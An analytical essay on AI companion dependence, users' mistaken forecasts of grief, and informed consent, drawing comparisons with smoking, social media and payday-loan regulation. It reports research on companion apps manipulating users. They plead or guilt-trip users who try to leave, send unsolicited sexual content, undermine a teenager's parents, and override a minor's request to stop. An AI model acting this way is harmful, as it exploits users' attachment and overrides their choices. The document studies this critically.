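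Some users were plainly grieving for GPT-4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning over the loss of a "friend of my heart", and a theme in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) is that losing GPT-4o was like losing a friend. Other people complained that the new model reasoned badly. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, a grieving user mentions people who had managed to transfer their companion to GPT-5.

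For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. For most of that time, GPT-4o was still available and its users were campaigning to keep it. Many of the posts therefore forecast a loss and express fear of it, and only about the last six weeks cover life after the final retirement. The posts also raise other matters, such as whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had behaved reasonably.

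De Freitas describes a later comparison in which posts about the Replika change contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss than posts about GPT-5. In both user communities, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for its return.

In these two cases users could still talk to something and hope to get the old companion back. A complete shutdown is a better test of permanent loss. Wu summarises a study by Banks of the closure of an app called Soulmate, where some users felt that software had stopped working and others that someone had died. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write that users report grief comparable to losing a person, and that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

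All this evidence comes from people who chose to speak up, and people who felt little had no strong reason to do so. The Replika posts came from 3,784 accounts. Even if every account belonged to someone in mourning, that would be only about 0.15% of the company's roughly 2.5 million active users. The posts are therefore almost no evidence of how the average user reacted. They are more relevant to dependence, because the people most likely to stay out of fear are probably also the ones who would suffer most, so their fear may be well founded.

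To show impact bias, researchers would need forecasts that the same people made before the loss. In the closest available study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion had ceased to exist. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. No corresponding figure exists for users who actually lost a companion, so the accuracy of these forecasts is unknown.

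Even the experiments in that paper measured imagined grief. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Expected mourning averaged 8 points if the update left the companion unchanged and 51 if it made the companion cold and uninterested. The latter average fell to 39 when the company also offered to restore the original. Users who leave by choice often have that option too, since they can usually sign up again. Knowing this might make leaving less frightening, though it also makes going back easier.

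### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Friendships often lapse when someone changes jobs or moves away. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the absence of such natural endpoints as a potentially harmful trait of AI companions. The user has to end the relationship deliberately, and the companion may argue against ending it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying it was leaving, 200 times on each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional appeal to keep the user there.

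| App | Replies with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, made no appeals to keep users from leaving. On the other apps, the most common appeal was that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion suggested that it would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

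The researchers then measured the effect on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. They could leave as soon as it replied. After a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. The other appeals had smaller effects. When the chatbot begged them not to leave because it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

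Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger also led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off, although it did not make them stay longer. Guilt explained none of the effects. In the follow-up conversations the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as they might have with a person.

To measure enjoyment, the researchers asked whether people had thought, on reading the reply, that it would be pleasant to continue. This is a forecast about staying, but it did not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message raised curiosity by more than 15 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment unchanged. The appeals therefore do not seem to work by making people expect more pleasure from the conversation. The researchers did not ask how bad people expected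 to feel if they left, so the appeals may still affect forecasts of loss.

An extra minute and a half of conversation is also very different from months of dependence. The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and people feel little guilt about leaving a stranger, though an established user might feel more. De Freitas argues that a companion that seems distressed makes leaving harder in two ways, because the user gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need them. He predicts that such appeals will work better on people with stronger attachments. The "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, which does not support his prediction. However, ten extra minutes are too few to test the effect of attachment, and that message appeals to curiosity rather than guilt.

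If he is right, guilt and forecasting could be part of the same process. A user who reads every night that the companion can't bear to be alone may come to expect weeks of guilt after deleting it. It is unknown whether that forecast would be too high, but it could be, because the messages about the companion's suffering would stop once it was deleted.

Needy appeals may also drive people away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of the replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the chatbot begged and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm. The "one more thing" message, which held people longest, had the lowest average at 43, about the same as the neutral reply.

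### Questionnaires that ask about an imagined loss

Respondents must forecast their feelings to answer questions about an imagined loss, so overestimating the pain can inflate their dependence scores. The Replika survey included one such question, about whether life would have less meaning without the companion.

A hypothetical dependence scale has five questions, each scored from 0 to 100, and a cut-off of 50 for the average score. Three questions ask about things that have already happened, such as failed attempts to cut down, and a user scores 40 on each. The other two ask how much distress he would feel if he lost access. He predicts 70 on both but would actually feel 40. His average is (3 × 40 + 2 × 70) ÷ 5 = 52, so he counts as dependent, although he would have averaged 40 if his forecasts had been accurate.

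The distortion may vary between users. If the most attached users make the least accurate forecasts, as the students most in love did, their scores will rise the most. The scale would then exaggerate the difference between attached and unattached users and overstate the link between attachment and dependence.

A high forecast can be a sign of dependence even if it overstates how bad the loss would be. If a man keeps a companion because he is certain he could not cope without it, his fear is part of his dependence, whether or not it is justified. Questions about an imagined loss can measure that fear well, but the answers are misleading when researchers use them to measure how much people suffer after actually losing a companion.

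Existing scales can also miss people who feel dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who regularly used general-purpose chatbots, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent but did not score as dependent on existing measures. These 74 mostly described handing tasks to the chatbot and fearing that their own abilities would decline. Few used it to manage their feelings. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of how widely the meaning of "dependence" varies than of the size of any forecasting error.

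Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about absences that have already happened, such as an outage or a holiday without a signal. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they asked people each Friday about conversations that had just stopped. People remember past feelings imperfectly, but a man who recalls being restless for one evening during an outage has at least been through it. If he also expects to be desolate for months without the companion, combining the two answers into a single score would hide a useful difference.

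## Whether a wrong forecast undermines consent

Someone may expect to stay detached from an AI companion and then find they cannot stop using it. Most theories of consent imply that their agreement to use it was still valid. People misjudge marriages and careers just as badly, and their consent to those still counts. The agreement's validity is more doubtful if the company could foresee the outcome and did not tell the user, or if the user is a minor. Asking users to consent again later helps less than it seems to, because by then they may be too attached to refuse.

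### What valid consent requires

Philosophers developed much of the theory of consent with medicine in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as something one person gives to another person's action on them, such as an examination or operation. Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to make the decision, has the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily.

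Using a companion fits this pattern less neatly than having an operation, because many of the actions are the user's own. But the company also stores what users confide, sends them messages they did not ask for, and may adjust the companion's replies to keep them talking. If a user's consent to all this is invalid, the company cannot defend the practices by saying the user agreed, but nobody gains the right to take the companion away.

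An adult student, under no pressure, might read an honest description of a companion app, including a warning that some users become dependent. She could pass a test on what she has read, and she signs up, sure that she could never get attached to software. Months later, she is cancelling plans with friends to stay home with it. She had the information, the capacity to decide and the freedom to refuse. Whether she understood enough to consent depends on how much understanding consent requires.

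*Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes a standard view on which a person's consent is valid only if they understand everything that the other party has a duty to disclose. Few people manage this. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of US cancer patients who had joined trials of new treatments. 29% of them wrongly agreed that the treatment was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Almost two thirds did not realise that the trial carried extra risks. If the standard view is right, a lot of medical research goes ahead without valid consent.

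Millum and Bromwich think a person needs to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The student understood all three. Her later attachment was a consequence of what she agreed to, and on this account she could consent without foreseeing it.

### Why a forecast might matter

Some medical decisions depend almost entirely on how the patient expects to feel. Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold, in *Affective Forecasting* (2008), argue that patients facing disability or declining health often have to guess how well they will adapt. Focalism, immune neglect, and a failure to foresee changes in their own values can distort that guess. A patient who refuses treatment because they expect lasting misery may be basing the decision on a mistaken forecast. Halpern and Arnold want clinicians to help patients notice such errors without overruling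 their decisions.

*Decision-making strategies* cites figures comparing patients' ratings of their quality of life with other people's guesses. On a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while people not on dialysis guessed 0.39. People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated theirs at 0.92, while people without one guessed 0.80. The gap between sick and healthy people's ratings shrinks when researchers ask people to think about how they would adapt.

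A person can also know a fact without grasping what it would mean for them. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* discusses patients considering brain electrodes to relieve chronic pain. One of its authors has argued that a rational decision requires vividly imagining the consequences for oneself, so such a patient needs to know the probability of a seizure and have some idea of what her life with seizures would be like. By this standard the student's understanding was poor, because she had read that some users become dependent but had not imagined lying awake wanting to open the app.

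She expected too small an effect, and medical patients can make the same mistake. According to *Divergent directions of bias*, patients choosing between types of dialysis focus on how well each one works and underestimate the inconvenience of repeating it for years. A choice that seemed acceptable at first becomes steadily more of a burden.

*Law and the Emotions* (Blumenthal, 2005) considers what forecasting errors mean for the law, including for surrogacy and advance directives. In both cases, people make decisions for their later selves based on a forecast. A woman who agrees to carry a child for someone else has to predict, before she is pregnant, how she will feel about giving the baby up. A person who writes an advance directive decides what treatment they should get if they later become too ill to say.

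Lawmakers concerned that a surrogate may wrongly predict how she will feel can let her change her mind, or tell courts not to enforce her promise, without declaring her incapable of consenting. The same reasoning supports making AI companions easy to quit more than it supports stopping people from starting to use them.

### Marriage, careers and paternalism

A wrong forecast does not by itself make consent invalid. Many people marry with mistaken expectations, have children without knowing how tired they will be, or train for years to enter professions they turn out to hate. They may regret these choices, but the choices were still theirs. *Using emotion to guide decisions*, a set of four studies, treats expected happiness as an ordinary consideration in choices about careers, education, politics and health. A rule that discounted every choice based on such a forecast would leave people with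 few important choices of their own.

Gligorov (2009), in *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting*, defends this position against Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain, who had compared forecasting errors to a psychological distortion that can remove a patient's capacity and thought some paternalism might be justified to prevent decisions based on them. Gligorov replies that patients have capacity if they can understand the medical facts, apply them to their own case and give reasons that fit their values. Someone who overestimates how miserable an illness will make them can do all of this. Doctors can treat a depressed patient and then ask again, but a person with impact bias has no unbiased state to return to, because nearly everyone has the bias.

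Gligorov goes too far in calling the bias incorrigible. The football fans who filled in a diary made milder and probably more accurate forecasts, and thinking about adaptation brings healthy people's estimates closer to patients' own ratings. But this further weakens the case for paternalism, because if a few minutes of reflection can improve a forecast, a doctor or a company can prompt that reflection and let the patient or user decide.

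Gligorov also suggests that doctors can predict a patient's feelings better than the patient can. Doctors have this advantage because they have watched many patients recover, and a company with millions of users may have a similar one. Being an outsider is not enough, since students in the Midwest wrongly expected other students to be happier in California.

A refusal usually has to be respected even when it is badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who turns down safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood the facts, with no time left to correct him. Doctors still may not force the surgery on him, but consent based on the same misunderstanding might not authorise it. People should therefore be free to delete a companion whatever their reasons. A company has less right to rely on the agreement of someone who stays only because they expect unbearable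 grief if they leave.

### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot forecast some experiences at all. These experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and they change what people care about. Her main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, is becoming a parent. Someone without children cannot know what having their own child will be like, and having one may change the preferences by which they would judge the result.

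On this view, newcomers have a worse problem than a forecast that is 30 points too low, because they have nothing to base a forecast on. Paul does not conclude that such choices are irrational. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which she rejects only one way of making them, which is to imagine how each outcome would feel, give it a value and choose accordingly. People can instead ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become.

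Probably few users of AI companions change that much. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, average feelings moved by only a few points out of 100. Attachment is also not wholly new to someone who has been homesick or lost a partner. The student did not believe that software could make her feel that way. Paul's account fits better if a companion becomes the main relationship in someone's life and changes what they want from other people.

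Even then, consent may still be valid. *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?* argues that the transformative features of psychedelic treatment only appear to undermine patients' consent to it. A post on the BMJ's blog site points out that the law accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery, although both are unpredictable. Millum and Bromwich also hold that people can accept unknown risks as long as nobody is hiding those risks from them.

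If Paul is right, an honest description of a companion should state that a newcomer cannot tell how living with it will feel. It could also include how many earlier users were glad they had started. But the companion may have helped form the preferences by which those users judge it, so their satisfaction would not settle whether a newcomer with different preferences should want the same.

### Three users

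Suppose a widower pays for a year of the same app the student uses because he expects it to end his loneliness. Three months later he is as lonely as before and bored with the app. He has wasted some money, but he got the product he agreed to and can stop using it. His consent was valid unless the company had promised him the result or he believed he was getting treatment. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* describes a concern about "therapeutic misconception", in which users overestimate what a chatbot can do. Someone who takes a companion for a therapist is wrong about what the product is, and that mistake invalidates consent even under Millum and Bromwich's short list of what a person must understand.

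The student has a better complaint. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, defined dependence partly by what had become less important than the companion. By that definition, her cancelled plans are stronger evidence of dependence than her hours of use. She consented to the first conversation, but that consent may not extend to everything that followed. Participants interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs of their own and made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

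Companions can also move from friendship to romance when the user has asked only for friendship. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a study that found roughly 800 reviews of Replika reporting unsolicited sexual content and ignored requests to stop. Users who agree to chat have not agreed to this. If the student's companion changed in such ways, she can object that it went beyond what she had accepted, whatever she had forecast. She has much less to complain about if the companion stayed the same and she grew fond of it.

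A man who asks an assistant for help with a cover letter, then comes back the next evening to talk about his job search, has made no forecast that could be wrong. He accepted the terms for a general-purpose assistant, but he didn't really decide to have a companion. Still, people aren't wronged when they make friends at work without having consented to a friendship.

The user had no occasion to say no. The company could create one by asking him, after several evenings of personal conversation, whether he wants the assistant to keep responding like a confidant. By then he would know more than a newcomer does, but the trial that Shi and colleagues described suggests he might already prefer confiding in an AI.

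### When the company can predict better than the user

Millum and Bromwich use a pair of cases to show why the other party's knowledge matters. A researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and may have other, unknown risks. The drug also has risk C. In one case, nobody has discovered C yet, and the volunteer's consent is valid. In the other, the researcher knows about C and leaves it out, and the consent is invalid. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, but the second researcher controls the decision by withholding a known risk.

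The same reasoning applies to AI companions, with the companion in place of the drug and the chance of dependence in place of C. A new company that has no idea how many users will become dependent can say so, and its users' consent is valid. If an established company has found a pattern in its records and keeps it quiet, it is in the position of the second researcher. A company could not protect itself by refusing to look, since Millum and Bromwich specify that the first researcher's ignorance is not negligent.

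They limit the duty to information that the person would reasonably expect to receive. Companies could argue that customers don't expect a seller to predict their feelings for them. That argument is fair for a product like a sofa, but less convincing for one that invites people to confide in it and whose makers advertise it as caring about them.

A company may also be able to tell which users are most at risk. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new users will become dependent, and that the company uses its records to flag 100 people, including 40 of those 50. The risk is 40% in the flagged group and about 1% for everyone else. A general warning of a 5% risk would be true on average but seriously misleading for the people who most need it. Individual warnings would be more informative, but the company would have to analyse their private conversations to provide them.

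Companies also have a financial motive not to warn users about dependence. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate from the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions. At that rate, someone who talks for two hours a day brings in about $0.42 if they leave after a week and about $22 if they stay for a year. Ark Invest thought advertising could increase the hourly figure fivefold. Muldoon and Parke argue that this gives companies a reason to deepen dependence, and they criticise Replika's maker for aiming advertisements at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

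Profiting from a customer's mistake does not make the sale invalid. A bakery, for example, profits from people who wrongly expect to eat only one biscuit. The objection is stronger if the company caused the mistake, or knew about it and designed the product to exploit it.

Better predictions give the company a reason to tell users more, but they do not entitle it to decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that algorithms will predict which treatments patients will be glad to have had, even when the patients refuse them. Such a prediction would be especially suspect for companions, because dependence itself might make a user glad to have started.

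Disclosure may not be enough if a chatbot's design encourages dependence, but researchers disagree about what else to do. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe a workshop where 13 researchers considered which chatbot features should be removed. Some wanted designers to curb flattery and human-like traits, while others thought users should be free to choose emotionally responsive systems.

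### When the user is a minor

Hawkins and Charland (2020), in *Decision-Making Capacity*, note that the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, and sometimes extends this presumption to children who meet certain criteria. An adult therefore does not have to prove that they can forecast their feelings. A 13-year-old usually has no such presumption, so a companion company cannot assume that their tap on "I agree" is valid consent. The presumption protects adults from having other people run their lives, and other people already make many decisions for a child, so this difference does not depend on teenagers being worse forecasters than adults.

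A parent who consents on a child's behalf has to forecast the child's attachment, usually without seeing the conversations. The companion may also affect how much weight the child gives the parent's view. When the parents of one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her.

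Minors' refusals should count even where they cannot give valid consent. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a user described telling a system to stop, and the system openly said it would continue. A parent's consent at sign-up could not make it acceptable for a system to override a minor's refusal in this way.

### Consent renewed over time

If a new user knows too little, a company could ask for consent again later. After a month, users know how they spend their evenings and whether the conversations still help. Renewal also makes sense because the product changes, and agreement to an earlier version is a poor guide to whether someone would accept a later one. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) points out that providers have altered companions in the middle of relationships, and that users could not prevent or reverse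 the changes from within the relationship.

The weakness is that the person who renews the agreement is already attached. For the woman in the earlier projection bias example, losing the companion would hurt by 35 points after one month and 50 after two. Suppose having her evenings back would be worth 40 points to her throughout. She would leave if asked after one month, because 40 is more than 35, but she would stay if asked after two, because losing the companion would then hurt more than the evenings are worth.

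An early check would therefore catch her in time, but when she has the least experience to judge from. When a company asks users to accept a new version of a companion, the choice is even less free, because refusing may mean losing the companion.

A user who has grown attached to an AI companion is not always wrong to stay with it. People who have been married for years would also find it painful to leave, and that alone doesn't make their commitment suspect. They may have come to value something they could not appreciate before. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) acknowledges how hard it is to distinguish a legitimate change in someone's preferences from undue influence by an AI system. One possible test is whether the user would have accepted the attachment if she had been told at the start how it would come about. The student might not have minded growing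 fond of a good listener, but she might well have objected to a companion that pleaded with her whenever she tried to leave.

Users could instead set a limit on the first day and make it hard to lift later. This protects the student from choices she might make once attached, but it binds her to a decision she made when she knew least about what using the companion would be like. Advance directives raise the same problem, since a healthy person may refuse treatment without foreseeing how well they would adapt to being sick.

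A third possibility is to have users take a short break before asking whether they want to stay, much as some waiting periods in medicine separate a request from the decision. The user would then have experienced some of the loss instead of only imagining it. But the break would have to be long enough. If distress starts at 60 points and halves every two weeks, it is still about 42 after one week, so a user who took a one-week break would experience the worst of leaving and little of the recovery. The company should ask the question in a plain notice rather than through the companion, because a companion's recent requests for reassurance could influence the answer.

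### Moral consent and legal agreement

Consent can be legally valid but morally flawed, or the reverse. In contract law, the student's mistake about her own feelings would not normally release her from a subscription. A court would consider whether she agreed to the terms, whether the company misled or pressured her, and whether the terms were fair. Minors can often cancel contracts more easily than adults, but this is because of their age, not how well they forecast their feelings.

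Data protection consent covers what a company does with personal information. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The student could let the company store her messages without letting it use them to keep her talking. If she withdraws her consent, the company may have to stop using her data, but she will be as attached as before. Companies can also process some data on other legal grounds, without consent.

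Rules against deceiving consumers concern the company's behaviour. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission considers whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It does not have to show that any particular customer's consent was invalid. If the company promised the widower that its app would end loneliness and had no evidence for it, the promise could be deceptive even if he had never believed it. These rules would probably not help him if the company made no such promise and he hoped for too much.

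The man with the cover letter is the hardest case. He accepted a contract for an assistant, may have agreed to the use of his data, and heard no false claims about companionship. He has little to object to under general consumer and data rules, so any further protection would have to come from companion AI rules that also cover general-purpose assistants.

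## How rules for other products deal with mispredicted feelings

Governments regulate several products whose later effects people misjudge, including cigarettes, payday loans, cosmetic surgery and gambling. They usually justify these rules by citing disease, debt, coercion and pressure from sellers, and seldom mention that people mispredict their feelings. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these rules, and the results are relevant to the mistakes that companion users may make. In payday lending, for example, limits on what lenders could offer reduced borrowing several times more than information did.

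### Cigarette warnings and forecasts of quitting

Someone who starts smoking can misjudge how likely they are to fall ill and how hard it will be to stop. The second mistake is much like underestimating one's attachment to an AI companion, but US cigarette warnings are mostly about illness.

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised a rule that would put 11 new warnings, each with a picture, on cigarette packs and advertisements. The FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* describes them as depicting lesser-known health risks. They cover physical harms such as bladder cancer, cataracts and amputation. The FDA left out the warning that cigarettes are addictive, which was first on the list of nine that Congress drew up in 2009.

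The new warnings have never appeared on American packs, which still carry text warnings that Congress chose in 1984. A federal court in Georgia set the rule aside in August 2025, and Philip Morris has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision (Caulder, 2026, *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*). In August 2026 a different appeals court upheld a Texas judge's order postponing the rule (Regulatory Oversight, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule*). Judge Willett (2026), writing for that court, objects that the rule requires eleven warnings, although Congress prescribed nine and gave the agency only limited power to adjust them.

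E-cigarettes have had a more relevant label since 2018, when the FDA began requiring packs to carry a warning that nicotine is an addictive chemical. But a buyer who believes the warning may still expect to be one of the people who can stop, and the label doesn't include any estimate of how many can't.

Picture warnings on cigarette packs seem to make some smokers try to quit. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) put either picture or text warnings on the packs of about 2,100 American smokers for four weeks. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. The trial tested warnings about disease on people who already smoked, so it provides little evidence about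 whether a label can keep someone new to smoking from underestimating addiction.

Teenagers who already smoke are poor at predicting whether they will stop. *The role of smoking intentions in predicting future smoking among youth* (Wakefield, Kloska and colleagues, 2004) used surveys that asked American students, mostly aged 17 or 18, whether they would be smoking in five years. About one in nine of the regular smokers said they definitely would not. Among the 67 of these who answered a later survey, 59% still smoked regularly five or six years on, and 70% had smoked in the past month. Among regular smokers who had been less sure, the figures were 70% and 79%, so being certain made only a modest difference.

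Among students who had never smoked and were sure they would not be smoking in five years, only 3% had become regular smokers. The wrong forecasts came mainly from students who already had a smoking habit.

Other surveys suggest similar optimism. Scientific American's *Dangerous Optimism* cites a study in which 60% of teenage smokers believed they could smoke for a few years and then quit if they wanted to, compared with 26% of teenage non-smokers. Smoking may make teenagers more optimistic about quitting, or optimistic teenagers may be more likely to start. In *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021*, 28% of smokers expected to be smoke-free within a year, but nobody checked whether they succeeded.

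All these people were predicting what they would do. In *Stress-related expectations about smoking cessation and future quit attempts and abstinence*, 1,809 daily smokers who wanted to quit made something closer to an affective forecast. Of these, 23% expected to be more stressed as ex-smokers than they were at the time, 13% expected to be less stressed, and 64% expected no change.

Those forecasts were probably too gloomy. Taylor, McNeill and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in *Change in mental health after smoking cessation* (2014) and found that people who stopped smoking became less anxious and less stressed than people who carried on. The comparison is not conclusive, because people who manage to quit may already have had easier lives. But it fits the idea that smokers, like people who dread giving up an AI companion, expect quitting to feel worse than it does.

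Smokers who expected more stress were less likely to be abstinent at each follow-up, but only if they had tried to quit before. One explanation is that people learned from a failed attempt how they cope without cigarettes. If so, a companion user's fear of leaving deserves more weight when they have already tried to leave.

### Warning labels on social media

Several US states want similar labels on social media. Minnesota's law requires platforms to show a warning every time someone opens them, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Battles Big Tech Over Warning Labels For Social Media* (2026). The warning concerns mental health, so it relates more directly to feelings than a warning about bladder cancer does. A teenager who opens an app to cheer herself up and feels worse an hour later has mispredicted her feelings, and a label could in principle correct that error.

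The states describe their laws differently. Colorado told an appeals court that its law makes companies give young users "factual, research-based information" about the health effects of their products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). That is the usual reasoning for a health warning, and it does not depend on what users expected.

Opponents object that the science is too unsettled for a compulsory message. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups argued in a brief against the Colorado law that the required message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). This matters because American courts give the government more freedom to require commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial. NetChoice, a trade group for technology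 companies, argues that Minnesota's law turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*.

It is too early to know whether such labels change anyone's behaviour. Hoggard (2026) reported in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* that the Minnesota law was on hold on July 1, 2026. California's does not apply until January 2027 and already faces a lawsuit, described by Bilyk (2026) in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*. If a warning appears at every login, someone who opens the app 30 times a day will soon dismiss it without reading it.

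### What payday borrowers expect

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, usually for a fee of about $15 per $100. Many people can't repay it in full then, so they pay the fee and borrow again. Some may expect to take one loan and end up taking six. That forecasting error concerns behaviour and money rather than feelings, but it closely resembles that of a person who expects to use an AI companion for a difficult fortnight and still relies on it months later.

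Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether information could change this. Over two weeks, 77 stores in 11 states handed out loans in specially printed envelopes. The design varied at random from day to day:

- One envelope compared the loan's annual interest rate, 443%, with the rates on a credit card, a car loan and a mortgage.
- One added up the fees on a $300 loan, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, beside the much lower cost of credit card debt.
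- One showed how many times people typically renew a loan before paying it off.
- Customers in the control group got the company's ordinary envelope.

Bertrand and Morse then followed the customers' borrowing for about four months. People with the ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54.2% of their pay periods. The envelope that added up the fees lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. The envelope with interest rates reduced the amount by $38, and the one with typical repayment by $28.

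The envelope that showed typical outcomes was the one meant to correct overconfidence about repaying, but it had the smallest effect. In the main analysis, it did not reliably change how often people borrowed. The differences between the envelopes could be due to chance, so their ranking is uncertain, but the experiment provides no evidence that showing typical outcomes works better than showing a plain total of the cost.

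Some customers also received a savings planner listing small expenses they could cut, but it had no effect on how often they borrowed. Borrowers who rated their own self-control highly responded more to the fee totals than others did, which suggests that information may do less to help the people most at risk.

Later research found that most borrowers were not overconfident. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked 1,205 customers in Indiana how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks. Their average answer was 70%, and 74% of the control group did so, which means customers underestimated their borrowing by an average of 4 percentage points. A panel of 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics had expected them to underestimate it by about 30 points.

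Newcomers' error was much larger than the average. Customers who had taken out no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers learn because the stakes are high and they get clear feedback every payday.

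Young smokers seem not to learn in the same way, perhaps because they can't check a five-year forecast until five years have passed. Companion users are in both positions, because they can learn each week how much they use the companion but can't learn how they would cope without it until they stop.

Allcott and colleagues also asked whether people were content with the borrowing they predicted. They offered people $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks and measured how much guaranteed cash they would take instead. Suppose a woman expects a 70% chance of borrowing without the reward and a 50% chance with it. She has a 30% chance of collecting the $100 without changing her behavior, which is worth $30 to her. There is another 20% chance that the reward leads her to forgo a loan she would otherwise have taken. Going without that loan has drawbacks for her, so the $100 is worth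 only about $50 on average in those cases, and a 20% chance of $50 adds $10. If she is content with how much she expects to borrow, the offer is therefore worth about $40 to her. If she values it at more than that, she wants to borrow less than she expects to.

On average, people valued the reward 30% more than this reasoning implies. More than half said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt. They foresaw their borrowing and wanted to avoid it, and a more accurate forecast would not have helped them do so.

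The two studies can be reconciled. A borrower may know that she will renew her loan in two weeks without having worked out that three months of renewals cost $270. She therefore learns something from seeing the fees added up, but little from being told the typical number of renewals. That number might be more informative to new borrowers, who are the ones who mispredict how often they will renew.

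### The Texas disclosure form

Texas wrote the experiment's disclosures into law. Since January 2012, payday lenders there have had to give customers a form showing the fee totals, the interest rate comparison and the typical repayment pattern. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, compared Texas with other states and found that lending fell by 13% and stayed lower for at least six months. They could not tell which part of the form was responsible, because customers received all three together.

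Wang and Burke interpret the repayment figures as an attempt to counteract over-optimism about renewal, but the legislature may simply have wanted to do something mild about debt. Still, of the rules compared here, this one most clearly originated in research on people's mistaken expectations. The Texas Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner credited Bertrand and Morse by name in an early version of the form.

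The form also shows how much a "typical outcome" depends on who collects the data. According to the early version, which is based on a 2008 national survey, 4 of 10 people who take out a new payday loan will renew it five or more times. The current version, the Texas Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner's *Cost Disclosure*, uses lenders' reports from 2022.

| Of 10 people with a new loan | Early form | Current form |
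|---|---|---|
| Pay on time, without renewing | 2½ | 5¾ |
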